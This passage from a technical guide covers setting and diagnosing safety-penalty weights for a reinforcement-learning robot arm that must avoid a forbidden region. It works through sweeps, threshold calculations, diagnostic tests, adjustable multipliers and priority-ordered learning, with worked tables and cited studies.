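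These experiments are only indirect evidence about forbidden regions. The robot received no collision penalty, because early tests suggested that one would mainly hinder exploration without improving the final policy. A collision did end the episode, so the robot lost its chance of the bonus of 100 for reaching the goal. The penalties used in the experiments also allow gradual improvement, since an agent can make its actions a little smaller at a time. If an arm has learned to go through a block, changing its route gradually into a detour means passing through other routes that also enter the block, so it may keep crossing after the penalty is introduced.

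The timing of the switch can also go wrong. Freitag and colleagues say the threshold for switching greatly affects final performance, and they used different thresholds for different tasks. One of the four pendulum runs at a weight of 1 never switched. In some other environments, a policy that had succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second.

Earlier work that they cite had mixed results. Lars Leyendecker and others trained a robot for assembly by raising the weights on constraints as its success rate improved, which is close to what Knox and colleagues propose. Another group tried training in three stages and found the stages largely ineffective. Training in stages is worth trying when an arm freezes, but only in simulation, because the first stage gives the arm no reason to stay out of the forbidden region.

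### Sweeps

The most direct way to choose a weight is to train an agent at each of several weights and compare the results. Roy and colleagues measured how quickly this becomes expensive. Their character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each rule, ranging from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it:

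| Rules | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All kept the rule, and many also did well on the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 kept both rules and did well on the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None kept all three rules and did well on the task |

Each run took three million steps, so the largest sweep used about a billion. A good combination may have existed between the values they tried, and because they trained only one agent per combination, some failures may have been due to chance. Still, the rule that made good weights rare was the lava rule, which is much like a forbidden region. Lava lay in the way of the task, while looking at a marker hardly interfered with it.

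With one safety weight, a sweep is practical if the values are spaced closely enough. In the table of detours, an arm that averages 0.1 violations per attempt needs a weight between 7.8 and 30, and a sweep that multiplies the weight by ten can skip that range. Multiplying by three would always include a weight in that range, and 14 weights would cover values from 1 to about 1.6 million. Each weight needs several training runs and many test episodes. An agent with no violations in 1,000 test episodes, the number that Roy and colleagues used, could still enter the region in about 0.3% of episodes.

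### Calculating the weight

A program can calculate the threshold exactly in a small problem. The algorithm from Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar first finds every policy that is best at some weight. It then selects the ones that fully meet the ethical objective and solves for the weights at which they beat all the others from every state.

Their example is a small game in which a piece of rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 on each step before that. It loses 10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and earns 10 for pushing it into a bin. Three policies are best at some weight, with these discounted returns:

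| Policy | Own goal | Penalty for throwing | Reward for using the bin | Weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

For these three policies, R is 4.08 and d is 2.4, so the simple bound gives 1.7, more than twice the exact threshold. The researchers suggest 0.71 as a weight that works, and a Q-learning agent trained in the resulting environment learned to use the bin.

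A weight so close to the threshold leaves little room for error. At 0.71, using the bin scores 2.294 and the next best policy scores 2.27. Q-learning with a table of exact values can rank these correctly, but a neural network might not, and a maximum-entropy agent choosing between the two at a temperature of 1 would use the bin only about 51% of the time. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the method is meant to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible. That is a good reason to avoid an enormous weight, but not to stop just above the threshold.

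In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the approach to several values ranked by importance. They apply it to a simulated vehicle that balances safety, comfort and its own progress, and the vehicle's behaviour depends on how these values are ranked.

This kind of calculation isn't practical for the arm, because the algorithm needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition between them. Dividing each of the arm's 18 state numbers into just ten levels would give 10¹⁸ states. The designer can instead apply the formula for w* to the measured returns of the policies from a sweep. The result is a lower bound on w*, because an untried policy may gain more per violation.

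### Trial and error

Most designers choose the weight by trial and error rather than by calculation or a systematic sweep. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Knox and colleagues had earlier found the same habit among autonomous-driving researchers.

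Booth and colleagues then tested how well such rewards carry over from one training set-up to another. They used a small grid world where an agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers ranked 5,196 of these functions by how well the trained agents fed themselves, under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated.

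They also asked 30 experts to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of these experts, 68% wrote a reward function overfitted to their own algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote one whose best policy didn't do the intended task. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, but an agent maximises the total reward over an episode.

The task had no forbidden region, and the exact percentages depend on the 30 participants. But the results support Knox and colleagues' warning about tuning rewards by trial and error. Changing the discount factor, the algorithm or the length of training is a reason to test the safety weight again.

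For the arm, a designer could combine these methods by starting at the break-even weight of the known shortcut with the highest reward, then tripling the weight until violations become rare enough, with several runs at each value. If the arm stops moving before that happens, the designer can try raising the penalty in stages or starting training from a policy that already follows a violation-free detour. If neither works, there may be no violation-free path, or the risks may be too small and varied for any usable weight to deter the agent from taking them all. In either case, a fixed weight is probably unsuitable.

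## Finding out why a trained agent enters the region

Suppose the trained arm still goes through the block. Raising the safety weight helps only if the weight was too low. The arm may instead have never found the detour, learned wrong values, or entered by chance because its policy is random. Seven tests can help separate these causes. Logging the rewards and scoring a safe trajectory come first because they need no retraining.

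### Logging each reward separately

For every episode, the designer logs the task return, the safety return, the weighted total and the number of violations. The two returns should be the raw values, before any weight or wrapper changes them.

The violation count should come from the geometry of the whole arm, not from the reward. The arm's penalty covers only the joints, so a link that passes through a corner of the block adds a violation while the safety return stays at zero. Raising the safety weight won't help in that case, because it multiplies a penalty of zero.

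If the reward favours the forbidden region, the total return typically rises during training while the safety return falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language-model agents, lists a similar symptom in a table. It attributes rising reward and falling accuracy to a check for correct answers that is missing or too weak, and rates the evidence for this as strong.

You can't tell how much a reward term contributes from its weight alone, so reading the configuration file can't replace logging. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, lists weights for one humanoid that range from −200 to −0.000000125. The tiny weight applies to joint acceleration, which can reach very large values, so that term's contribution may not be small.

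A frozen arm can also be identified from the logs, because it has almost no violations and a task return close to that of staying still. A rising total doesn't prove that the reward is the cause, since the total also rises when an agent improves from random movement to a mediocre route through the block, even if the detour would score higher.

### Scoring a known safe trajectory

The most useful test is to compare the agent's own path with one known to be safe. The designer scripts a path that reaches the target without a violation, or gets one from a motion planner, a program that searches for collision-free paths. The designer then replays this path in the training environment and adds up the rewards the learner would have received, using the same weights, wrappers, discount factor and time limit. The designer does the same for the agent's own episodes from the same starting position.

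If the agent's path scores higher than the safe path, the problem is the reward, and better training would not make the agent prefer that safe path. If the safe path scores higher, the problem is learning or exploration. The calculation is the same as for the reference trajectories before training, except that one trajectory now comes from the agent.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows why the comparison is necessary. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode, and the nearer pit is four steps from the start. All other steps give a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. When Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, the trained agent ended in a pit in all ten runs. It also did so in all ten runs when the reward was +20.

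| Reward for the pit | Return for reaching the goal | Return for entering the pit | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Exploration |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | The reward |

At +5, the agent would have earned more reward by walking to the goal. But the pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely had a chance to learn how much reward the goal gave. At +20, the agent had learned the best policy for the reward it was given, and the fault was in the reward itself. The behaviour looked the same in both cases, and Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for a fault in the reward.

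Jueng found the best policy with value iteration, an exact method that needs the full list of states and transitions. Value iteration can't be used for the arm, but the two returns are enough to find where the preference changes. The steps before the pit reduce the return by 0.285 after discounting, and the pit's reward is multiplied by 0.8574, so the two routes have equal returns when the pit's reward is (6.380 + 0.285) / 0.8574, or about 7.77. Jueng's search with value iteration gave 7.774.

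The test has limits whichever path scores higher. If the safe path scores lower, it may be a poor path, since a planner may return a slow or roundabout route. The designer should shorten it as far as possible before concluding that the reward is at fault. If the safe path scores higher, the agent is missing out on reward, but a better-executed crossing of the region might score higher still, and the agent could find it once the learning problem is fixed.

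To make the comparison fairer, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded trajectory with the unwanted behaviour and changing it only as much as needed to remove that behaviour. For the arm, this means bending the recorded path just enough to clear the block. If the original scores higher than the edited version, the reward probably has a loophole. The designer can also shorten the time the arm spends inside the block to check whether a neater crossing would score higher than the detour.

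Many published results don't allow this comparison. Of eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only three reported the return. Knox and colleagues point out that without the return, readers can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from an algorithm that failed to maximise it.

If the motion or the policy is random, the scores have to be averaged over many episodes. A maximum-entropy agent also earns entropy bonuses that a scripted path does not, so a small difference between the scores is inconclusive.

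*CriticHack* (2026) tests a closely related check on Robometer, a model that rewards robots based on images. The researchers scored successful attempts and attempts on the wrong object to predict which behaviour training would strengthen. In one block-stacking task, training on Robometer's rewards made stacking the wrong object more common. The researchers then put the other objects back in their original places before scoring each attempt, which removed the reward for moving them. The repaired reward passed the check. In three training runs with it, the robot ended with no wrong-object stacks, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

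The results were weaker on a real robot, where the repaired reward reduced wrong-object failures by 13.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 10 points, and left the success rate unchanged. The study concerns wrong objects, not forbidden regions, but it supports scoring good and bad behaviour under the same reward before training further. It also tested a stricter rule that removed the whole reward if any other object moved. This rule failed in a drawer-opening task because successful attempts often nudged other drawers. A designer who repairs a penalty should therefore score successful attempts again under the new reward.

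If the safe path scores higher, the next thing to check is whether the agent ever had a chance to learn it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a checklist for such cases, which includes whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether the reward arrives within about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.97 that horizon is 33 steps, shorter than the 40-step detour assumed earlier for the arm. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.

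The textbook also warns that clipping or a safety filter can turn many different proposed actions into the same executed one. The agent then appears to explore, but the arm's movement barely varies. Logging the difference between the proposed and executed actions would reveal this.

The designer can search the stored experience for episodes that went around the block. If there are none, they can add the planner's path to the stored data or start some episodes partway along it. If the agent then learns the detour, the problem was insufficient exploration. If it still returns to the block, the next step is to examine its value estimates.

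### Training on the safety reward alone

Training a new agent with the task reward switched off shows whether the arm can learn to avoid the block at all. If this agent still enters the block, the likely causes are a fault in the penalty code, observations that lack the information needed to detect the block, or a learning algorithm that isn't working. Changing the safety weight wouldn't fix any of these.

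In the task with the arch-shaped obstacle, Rietz and colleagues trained some baselines on avoidance first. These baselines learned to avoid the obstacle almost perfectly, so their later collisions didn't come from an inability to recognise it. The arm's 18 state numbers don't include the block's position, so an agent couldn't tell where the block was if the designer moved it between episodes.

An arm that stays still passes this test without learning anything. The designer should therefore start episodes close to the block, some with the arm already moving towards it, and some inside the block if the simulator allows it. Even then, passing shows only that the arm can avoid the block when it has no other task.

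An agent's learned values can also reveal missing observations. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft. The researchers compared the agent's predicted return for each reward with the return it received. The predictions for the landing reward became inaccurate after touchdown, because the simulator waited many steps before giving the reward and the observations stayed constant during the wait. The predictions improved when the researchers added an observation for how long the craft had been still.

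### Comparing Q-values at the edge

Just outside the block, the arm can enter or turn away. With a separate Q-function for each reward, the designer can see what the agent expects from each choice. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain a choice by taking the difference between two actions for each reward:

$$\Delta_{task} = Q_{task}(s,\text{enter}) - Q_{task}(s,\text{turn away})$$

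$$\Delta_{safe} = Q_{safe}(s,\text{enter}) - Q_{safe}(s,\text{turn away})$$

An agent that picks the best action enters when Δ_task + wΔ_safe is positive, where w is the safety weight. To check the predictions, the designer can force the arm to take each action in the simulator, let its usual policy continue, and add up the rewards. The result points to a cause:

- If both predictions are accurate and entering has the higher total, the exchange rate is too low.
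- If Q_safe predicts one violation but three follow, the agent underestimates the consequences of entering. This can come from the illusion of control or from ordinary estimation error.
- If Q_safe gives both actions about the same value, the agent hasn't learned where the region is.
- If Q_task gives turning away almost no value, the agent doesn't know that the detour leads to the target.
- If turning away has the higher total and the arm enters anyway, the fault lies in how the agent picks actions.

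The agent controls nine joints, so the designer can't list every action. Rietz and colleagues suggest sampling actions in a few important states and looking at the minimum, maximum and percentiles of their Q-values. The designer can use the simulator to label which sampled actions lead into the block.

The explanation is reliable only if both Q-functions describe the policy the agent follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an agent that broke this condition by adding separately learned Q-functions, in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and kept walking into a wall. Its Q-values for walking into the wall included both the treasure and some gold it would collect later. Taking the treasure ended the episode, so walking into the wall had the higher estimated value.

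The remedy is again to learn each function for the combined policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the values are stored in a table and training meets standard conditions, each function converges to the correct values for the best overall policy. In the grid, the values learned this way ended close to the exact ones, while the separately learned values stayed far from them.

For continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues give soft actor-critic one Q-function per reward, plus one for the entropy bonus. They also measure each reward's influence, which is how much the agent's preferred change of action would differ without that reward. Because the total is a weighted sum, the definition simplifies to

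$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,|w_i|\;\bigl\lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \bigr\rVert$$

where λ is a step size common to all the rewards. The last factor measures how steeply Q_i changes with the action. A reward can therefore have a huge Q-value and almost no influence, if the agent expects to receive it whatever it does. Dividing by the sum over all rewards gives each one's share. In a healthy arm, the safety reward's share should rise as the hand approaches the block.

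MacGlashan and colleagues used influence to explain why a simulated two-legged robot stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot predicted almost no forward progress. They then gradually raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1. Across ten runs, the robot made more forward progress early in training than it did with a constant weight.

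The sign of a value can also reveal a bug. A reward that consists only of penalties can't have a positive return, yet both research groups found positive predictions for such rewards in Lunar Lander. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced theirs to small early errors from the optimiser, which grew as later updates built on them. In soft Q-learning, Q_safe can be positive without a bug because it includes entropy bonuses, so the check works only if the entropy bonus has its own Q-function.

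The evidence for these methods is mostly case studies. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards controlled nearly all of a successful lander's decisions, which a designer might not have noticed otherwise. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the values to non-experts as bars, one for each reward. But *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that explanations based on rewards need further steps before people can act on them.

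Extra Q-functions also make learning harder. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a simple version of the method did worse than ordinary soft actor-critic and needed two changes to the training procedure to catch up. They also warn that the Q-values describe only the current policy. Multiplying Q_safe by a larger weight shows what the current agent would prefer, but not what it would do after retraining.

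### Sweeping the safety weight

If the exchange rate looks too low, the designer can train agents at safety weights of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, with several random seeds at each, and plot violations against task success. The range should extend above the break-even weight calculated from the reference trajectories. For the arm with a repeated bonus, that weight is about 67, so a sweep that stopped at 30 would not reach it.

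If violations disappear near the calculated weight and success stays high, the exchange rate was probably the problem. If the arm keeps crossing far above that weight, the reward arithmetic doesn't explain its behaviour. An agent made of separately learned Q-functions can do this, as the hand on the grid did when it needed a weight of 2 instead of 0.5. If the arm goes from crossing to staying still without ever taking the detour, it probably hasn't learned the detour. If some seeds cross and others don't at the same weight, chance in exploration affects the outcome.

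A sweep on its own can give the wrong threshold. In Jueng's grid, the agent went into the pit at a pit reward of 5, although the goal scored higher under the objective until the pit reward reached 7.774. Someone who looked only at the agent's behaviour would have put the threshold too low and blamed the reward.

To evaluate their Lunar Lander rewards, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with five seeds per reward and took five saved policies from near the end of each run. Each policy then played five episodes, for a total of 125 per reward. This protocol would also suit a sweep over safety weights, where testing five weights would take 25 training runs.

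If 20% of seeds produce an arm that enters the region, a test of five seeds will include none of them about a third of the time. Even if the 125 episodes were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2.4%. The designer needs many more test episodes before relying on a weight.

Some researchers avoid the sweep by adjusting the weights automatically. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) does so while a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped learns to walk. This may make hand-tuning unnecessary, but it doesn't show why a particular weight failed.

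### Rescaling without changing the objective

Doubling the safety reward and halving its weight should change nothing, because the product is the same. If the agent's behaviour changes by more than the usual variation between seeds, some code is probably clipping or normalising the reward before applying the weight.

Suppose the penalty is 10, the weight is 1 and the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1 before weighting it. The learner then receives −1 for a violation. Doubling the penalty to 20 and halving the weight to 0.5 changes this to −0.5, because the code still clips the penalty to −1 but now multiplies it by 0.5. Normalising rewards before weighting them has the same effect, since it cancels the doubling but not the halving.

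This check doesn't require retraining. The designer can pass the same recorded episodes through the reward code twice and compare the numbers that reach the learner. However, the numbers will also match if a wrapper clips or normalises the weighted sum, because the sum hasn't changed. The designer can detect this by comparing the weighted sum with what the learner receives.

The designer can then multiply the whole weighted sum by ten, which keeps the ranking of trajectories the same but makes a maximum-entropy agent act less randomly. If the agent enters the region less often, many of its earlier entries were probably random. If it enters more often, entering probably already earned a higher total reward than staying out.

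The result of this second change has more possible explanations. Larger rewards also change the size of the learning updates, and a normalising wrapper can cancel the multiplication. Some versions of soft actor-critic adjust the temperature automatically, which can hide the effect. If the code uses a fixed temperature, lowering it directly is a cleaner test.

### Turning off action sampling

Finally, the designer runs the trained policy in two sets of episodes with the same starting positions. In one set the agent samples its actions as it did during training, and in the other it always takes its most probable action. If violations occur only with sampling, the random choice of actions is the likely cause. If they also occur without sampling, either the most probable actions lead the arm into the region or noise in its motion pushes it in.

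Muslimani and colleagues tested their landers without sampling actions. This is a sensible way to compare what agents have learned from different rewards, but it would miss violations caused by random actions. If the finished arm will sample its actions in use, its safety test has to sample them too.

The preferred action can also be misleading. Soft actor-critic usually represents the policy as a bell-shaped distribution and takes its mean when sampling is off. If the arm can pass the block on either side, the mean of the two directions may point straight into the block. Soft Q-learning has no such mean, so the designer can instead sample several hundred actions and choose the one with the highest Q-value.

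The sweep, the rescaling checks and the sampling comparison are best treated as good practice. Their logic is sound, but there is less evidence that they can diagnose a forbidden-region failure than there is for scoring trajectories or separating Q-values.

### A worked case on the arm

Suppose an arm trained on the weighted sum has the repeated bonus of 100, the penalty of 10 and the path lengths assumed earlier. The logs show that it arrives at step 20 with three violations. The designer scores this crossing, an edited version with only one violation, and a planner's detour that arrives at step 40:

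| Trajectory | Violations | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 100 | Total at w = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's crossing | 3 | 8,070 | 5,100 | −900 |
| Neater crossing | 1 | 8,090 | 7,100 | 5,100 |
| Planner's detour | 0 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| Staying still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 1, the arm's crossing scores 1,970 higher than the detour, so the reward is at fault. At a weight of 100, the detour scores higher than the arm's crossing but still lower than the neater crossing. A designer who scored only the arm's own path would stop at 100, and the arm could then learn to cross with one violation. The detour scores higher than the neater crossing only at weights above 200, so the designer chooses 300.

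Suppose the retrained arm stops in front of the block and stays there. Its total reward is 0 and the detour's is 6,100, so the rewards now favor the detour and the fault is elsewhere. At the edge of the block, Q_safe correctly predicts the penalties for entering, but Q_task gives turning away a value near zero because the stored data contain no episode in which the arm went around. The designer starts some episodes partway along the planner's path, and the arm learns the detour.

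In the final test, the arm has violations in 3 of 100 episodes with sampling and none without it. A reasonable next step is to lower the temperature and then run a much larger test. But the weight may still be too low for risky routes. The route that skims the block arrives at step 25, so it earns 1,500 more than the detour when it stays clear. Three violations subtract 9,000 at a weight of 300, so skimming has the higher expected total if it leads to three violations in fewer than about 17% of attempts (1,500 / 9,000).

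The same test could also help explain the baseline arm's original failure. The adapted agent that Rietz and colleagues trained provides a safe trajectory, and the sum of its mean task and safety returns can be compared with the baseline's. If the detour has the higher total, the illusion of control or a learning error caused the crossing, but if the crossing has the higher total, the reward scale is enough to explain it.

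### From symptom to cause

Several causes can be present at once, as in the worked case, so it is best to change one thing at a time and rescore the safe trajectory after each change.

Automatic diagnosis needs the same caution, because a wrong diagnosis can make an agent worse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests a system that looks for faults in a reward and then revises it. On one gridworld task, removing the detector for weak guidance cut the success rate from 93% to 64%. On another, removing the detector for reward hacking raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the system to damage a good reward. Each result comes from only three runs.

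The last column of the table below labels each entry with the strength of its evidence, as *What Broke & Why* does.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step | Support for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path scores higher than the best known safe path | Wrong exchange rate | Raise the safety weight above the break-even weight for the best crossing | Exact check in a gridworld, related study on robots |
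| Doubling a reward and halving its weight changes what the learner receives | Scale altered by clipping or normalisation | Apply the weights first, then check the numbers that reach the learner | Practice |
| The safe path scores higher, and Q_safe predicts fewer violations than follow | Composition error, if the agent adds separately learned Q-functions | Relearn both Q-functions for the combined policy | Proof for tables of values, case studies in simulation |
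| The safe path scores higher, and the stored data contain no detour | Unexplored detour | Add safe trajectories to the data or start episodes along them | Exact check in a gridworld, remedy is practice |
| The arm has few violations and makes no progress, and the penalty has most of the influence | Excessive penalty early in training | Start with a lower weight and raise it in stages | Demonstration on a simulated walker |
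| Violations disappear when sampling is off | Random entry | Lower the temperature, then test again with sampling | Practice |
| The arm enters even when trained on safety alone, or violations carry no penalty | Missing observations or faulty penalty code | Correct these before changing any weight | Practice, with one case study of missing observations |

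## Replacing the fixed weight with a constraint or a priority order

A fixed safety weight costs almost nothing to set up, and it can be good enough if it lies well above the break-even weight of every shortcut the designer can find. The alternatives take more work, and each one asks the designer for something other than a price:

| Approach | What the designer supplies | When it is worth the cost |
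|---|---|---|
| Constraint with an adjustable multiplier | A limit on average violations | A known violation rate is acceptable, and training takes place in simulation |
| Priority order with a tolerance | The loss of safety return that counts as negligible | No gain on the task may pay for a violation, and nobody knows in advance how safe the agent can be |
| Safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions | A model of the robot and a bound on the model's errors | A violation would do real damage, during training or afterwards |

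### A multiplier that rises with violations

A constrained learner trains on the task reward minus λ times the number of violations. After each round of training, the program measures C, the average number of violations per episode, and corrects the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\bigr)$$

Here d is the limit and η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned weight, which rises while violations exceed the limit and can fall again once the agent is safer than the limit requires.

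In the first example with the arm, the path through the block took 10 steps with four violations and the detour took 30 steps with none, so the two were level at a price of 5. Suppose the limit is one violation per episode, η is 0.4, and the agent finds the best path for the current multiplier in every round:

| Round | Multiplier | Best path | Violations | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
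| 1 | 0 | Through | 4 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Through | 4 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | Through | 4 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 3.6 | Through | 4 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | Through | 4 | +1.2 |
| 6 | 6.0 | Around | 0 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 5.6 | Around | 0 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 5.2 | Around | 0 | −0.4 |
| 9 | 4.8 | Through | 4 | +1.2 |

Rounds 5 to 8 then repeat for ever. They average exactly one violation, so the learner meets its limit, but it still crosses the block in every fourth round. A designer who stops training after round 9 keeps a policy that commits four violations per episode. The relevant violation count therefore comes from a separate test of the saved policy.

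Real learners change their policy gradually, but their multipliers swing in a similar way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets violations continue. The basic update only adds up past excesses, so Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed adding a term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation. No controller could remove the alternation in the table, though, because an agent with only those two paths must mix them to average one violation.

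The multiplier's main advantage over a fixed weight is that it adapts to the reward scale. When the penalty per step grew tenfold in the first example, a fixed weight of 6 was no longer enough. The adjustable multiplier would still exceed the new break-even value of 50, but only after 42 rounds instead of five.

The step size also has to suit the reward scale, and choosing it can require the same sweep over fixed weights that the method was meant to avoid. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its step size and an upper limit on the multiplier by testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The limit is the largest value up to which agents keep more than 75% of the return they earn with no multiplier. It was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two more. During training, the average multiplier peaked at between a quarter and a half of that limit,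 within three episodes in most environments, and then slowly declined. This suggests that agents need the largest multiplier early on, so a fixed weight that is right at the start may be too high later.

A designer who cares about the worst episodes can limit violations in those episodes instead of limiting the overall average. Skalse and colleagues mention methods by Yinlam Chow and others that constrain the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of episodes, such as the worst quarter. An arm that crosses the block in one episode out of four, with four violations each time, averages one violation overall but four in its worst quarter, so a limit of one on the worst quarter would rule it out. The path that clips a corner would still pass because it has one violation in every episode.

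If the limit for a forbidden region is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because no episode has fewer than zero violations. If random actions cause an average of 0.1 violations per episode, the multiplier in the example gains 0.04 per round, or 40 over 1,000 rounds. It may keep climbing until staying still is the arm's best option. A small positive limit or a cap on the multiplier prevents this.

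Constrained learning also needs violations, since the multiplier rises only after they occur. With 100 episodes per round, the arm in the table commits 2,000 violations before it first takes the detour. For this reason, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) calls such methods unsuitable for training directly on physical robots.

### From a strict order to a tolerance

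A priority order measures safety relative to the best return the agent can achieve, whereas a constraint requires the designer to set a limit before knowing how safe the agent can be. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári introduced priority orders to reinforcement learning in 1998. According to Rietz and colleagues, the three wanted to resolve conflicts like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Changjian Li and Krzysztof Czarnecki applied lexicographic priorities to urban driving in 2019.

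Skalse and colleagues generalised the 1998 algorithm in 2022. Their agent learns one Q-function per reward and chooses actions in stages. It lists every available action, keeps those whose Q_safe is within a tolerance of the best, and picks the one with the highest Q_task among them. The same restriction applies inside the Q-learning update for the task:

$$Q_{task}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{task}(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r_{task} + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{safe}(s')} Q_{task}(s',a')\Bigr)$$

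A_safe(s′) is the set of actions that pass the safety stage in the next state. Restricting the Q_task update to these actions avoids the illusion of control, in which Q_task includes the value of future actions that the safety stage would block.

With a tolerance of zero, this is the algorithm from 1998. A zero tolerance causes trouble because learned values always contain small errors. If the network's values for two equally safe moves are −0.001 and −0.003, the agent discards the second, even if it is the only move that leads to the target.

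Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns the correct order in a finite problem if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. Designers usually can't know that gap. For a larger tolerance τ, the final safety return falls short of the best by at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10, which equals the penalty for a whole violation on the arm. The bound is much larger than τ because small losses of safety from each action can add up over an episode.

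When there are too many actions to list, as with a nine-jointed arm, Skalse and colleagues train the policy network directly. The learner improves safety until the safety return levels off at some value k, then improves task performance while keeping the safety return above k − τ. A multiplier enforces this constraint, as in constrained learning. Both processes run at once, but at different speeds.

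Each update then follows a weighted sum of two gradients, where a gradient is the change to the network that raises a return fastest. With two rewards, the effective safety weight is

$$\frac{\beta_{safe}}{\beta_{task}} + \lambda$$

where each β is the learning rate for that reward. The proof requires the task's learning rate to shrink towards zero relative to the safety reward's, so this weight grows without limit. In effect, the method is a weighted sum whose weight never stops rising. Only the final policy is safe, and Skalse and colleagues say plainly that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning.

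### The prioritised method, step by step

PSQD, the method that took the arm around the block, applies the filtering of actions to continuous movement. It works as follows:

1. Train Q_safe on the safety reward alone, with no restriction on actions.
2. In each state, permit every action a for which max Q_safe(s, a′) − Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance and the maximum runs over all actions a′.
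3. Train Q_task with soft Q-learning, using only permitted actions both for moving and for estimating future rewards.

If c(s, a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other, the finished agent chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto c(s,a)\,\exp\bigl(Q_{task}(s,a)\bigr)$$

This is the same as adding ln c to Q_task, where ln c is 0 for a permitted action and minus infinity for a forbidden one. Rietz and colleagues conclude that their form of the priority order has an equivalent single reward. But that reward depends on a Q-function learned beforehand, so a designer could not write it down in advance.

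A random movement of nine joints is seldom in the permitted set. The program therefore samples actions from the avoidance policy, whose most likely actions are permitted, and discards any outside the set. It then chooses among the rest according to Q_task.

The same procedure handles longer lists of priorities if the designer trains them in order, starting with the highest. Rietz and colleagues gave the point in the arch task a second goal on the right. The point went up first and then across when the goal at the top had priority, and across first when they swapped the priorities. Training the lower-priority skills separately and combining them afterwards can fail, because two skills with opposite aims may have no permitted action in common.

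Suppose that the arm has four possible moves at the edge of the block:

| Move | Q_safe | Q_task |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the block | −10 | 90 |
| Skim the edge | −1.2 | 80 |
| Go alongside | −0.4 | 60 |
| Back away | 0 | 40 |

A tolerance of 1 permits the last two moves, and the arm goes alongside the block because that move has the higher Q_task. A tolerance of 0.2 permits only backing away, so the arm makes no progress. A tolerance of 2 lets it skim the edge, and a tolerance of 10 lets it enter.

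Rietz and colleagues found the same three outcomes when they varied the tolerance in the arch task, with five training runs for each value:

| Tolerance | Safety | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 and 0.25 | Optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 and 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 and 100 | Moves through the obstacle | Optimal |

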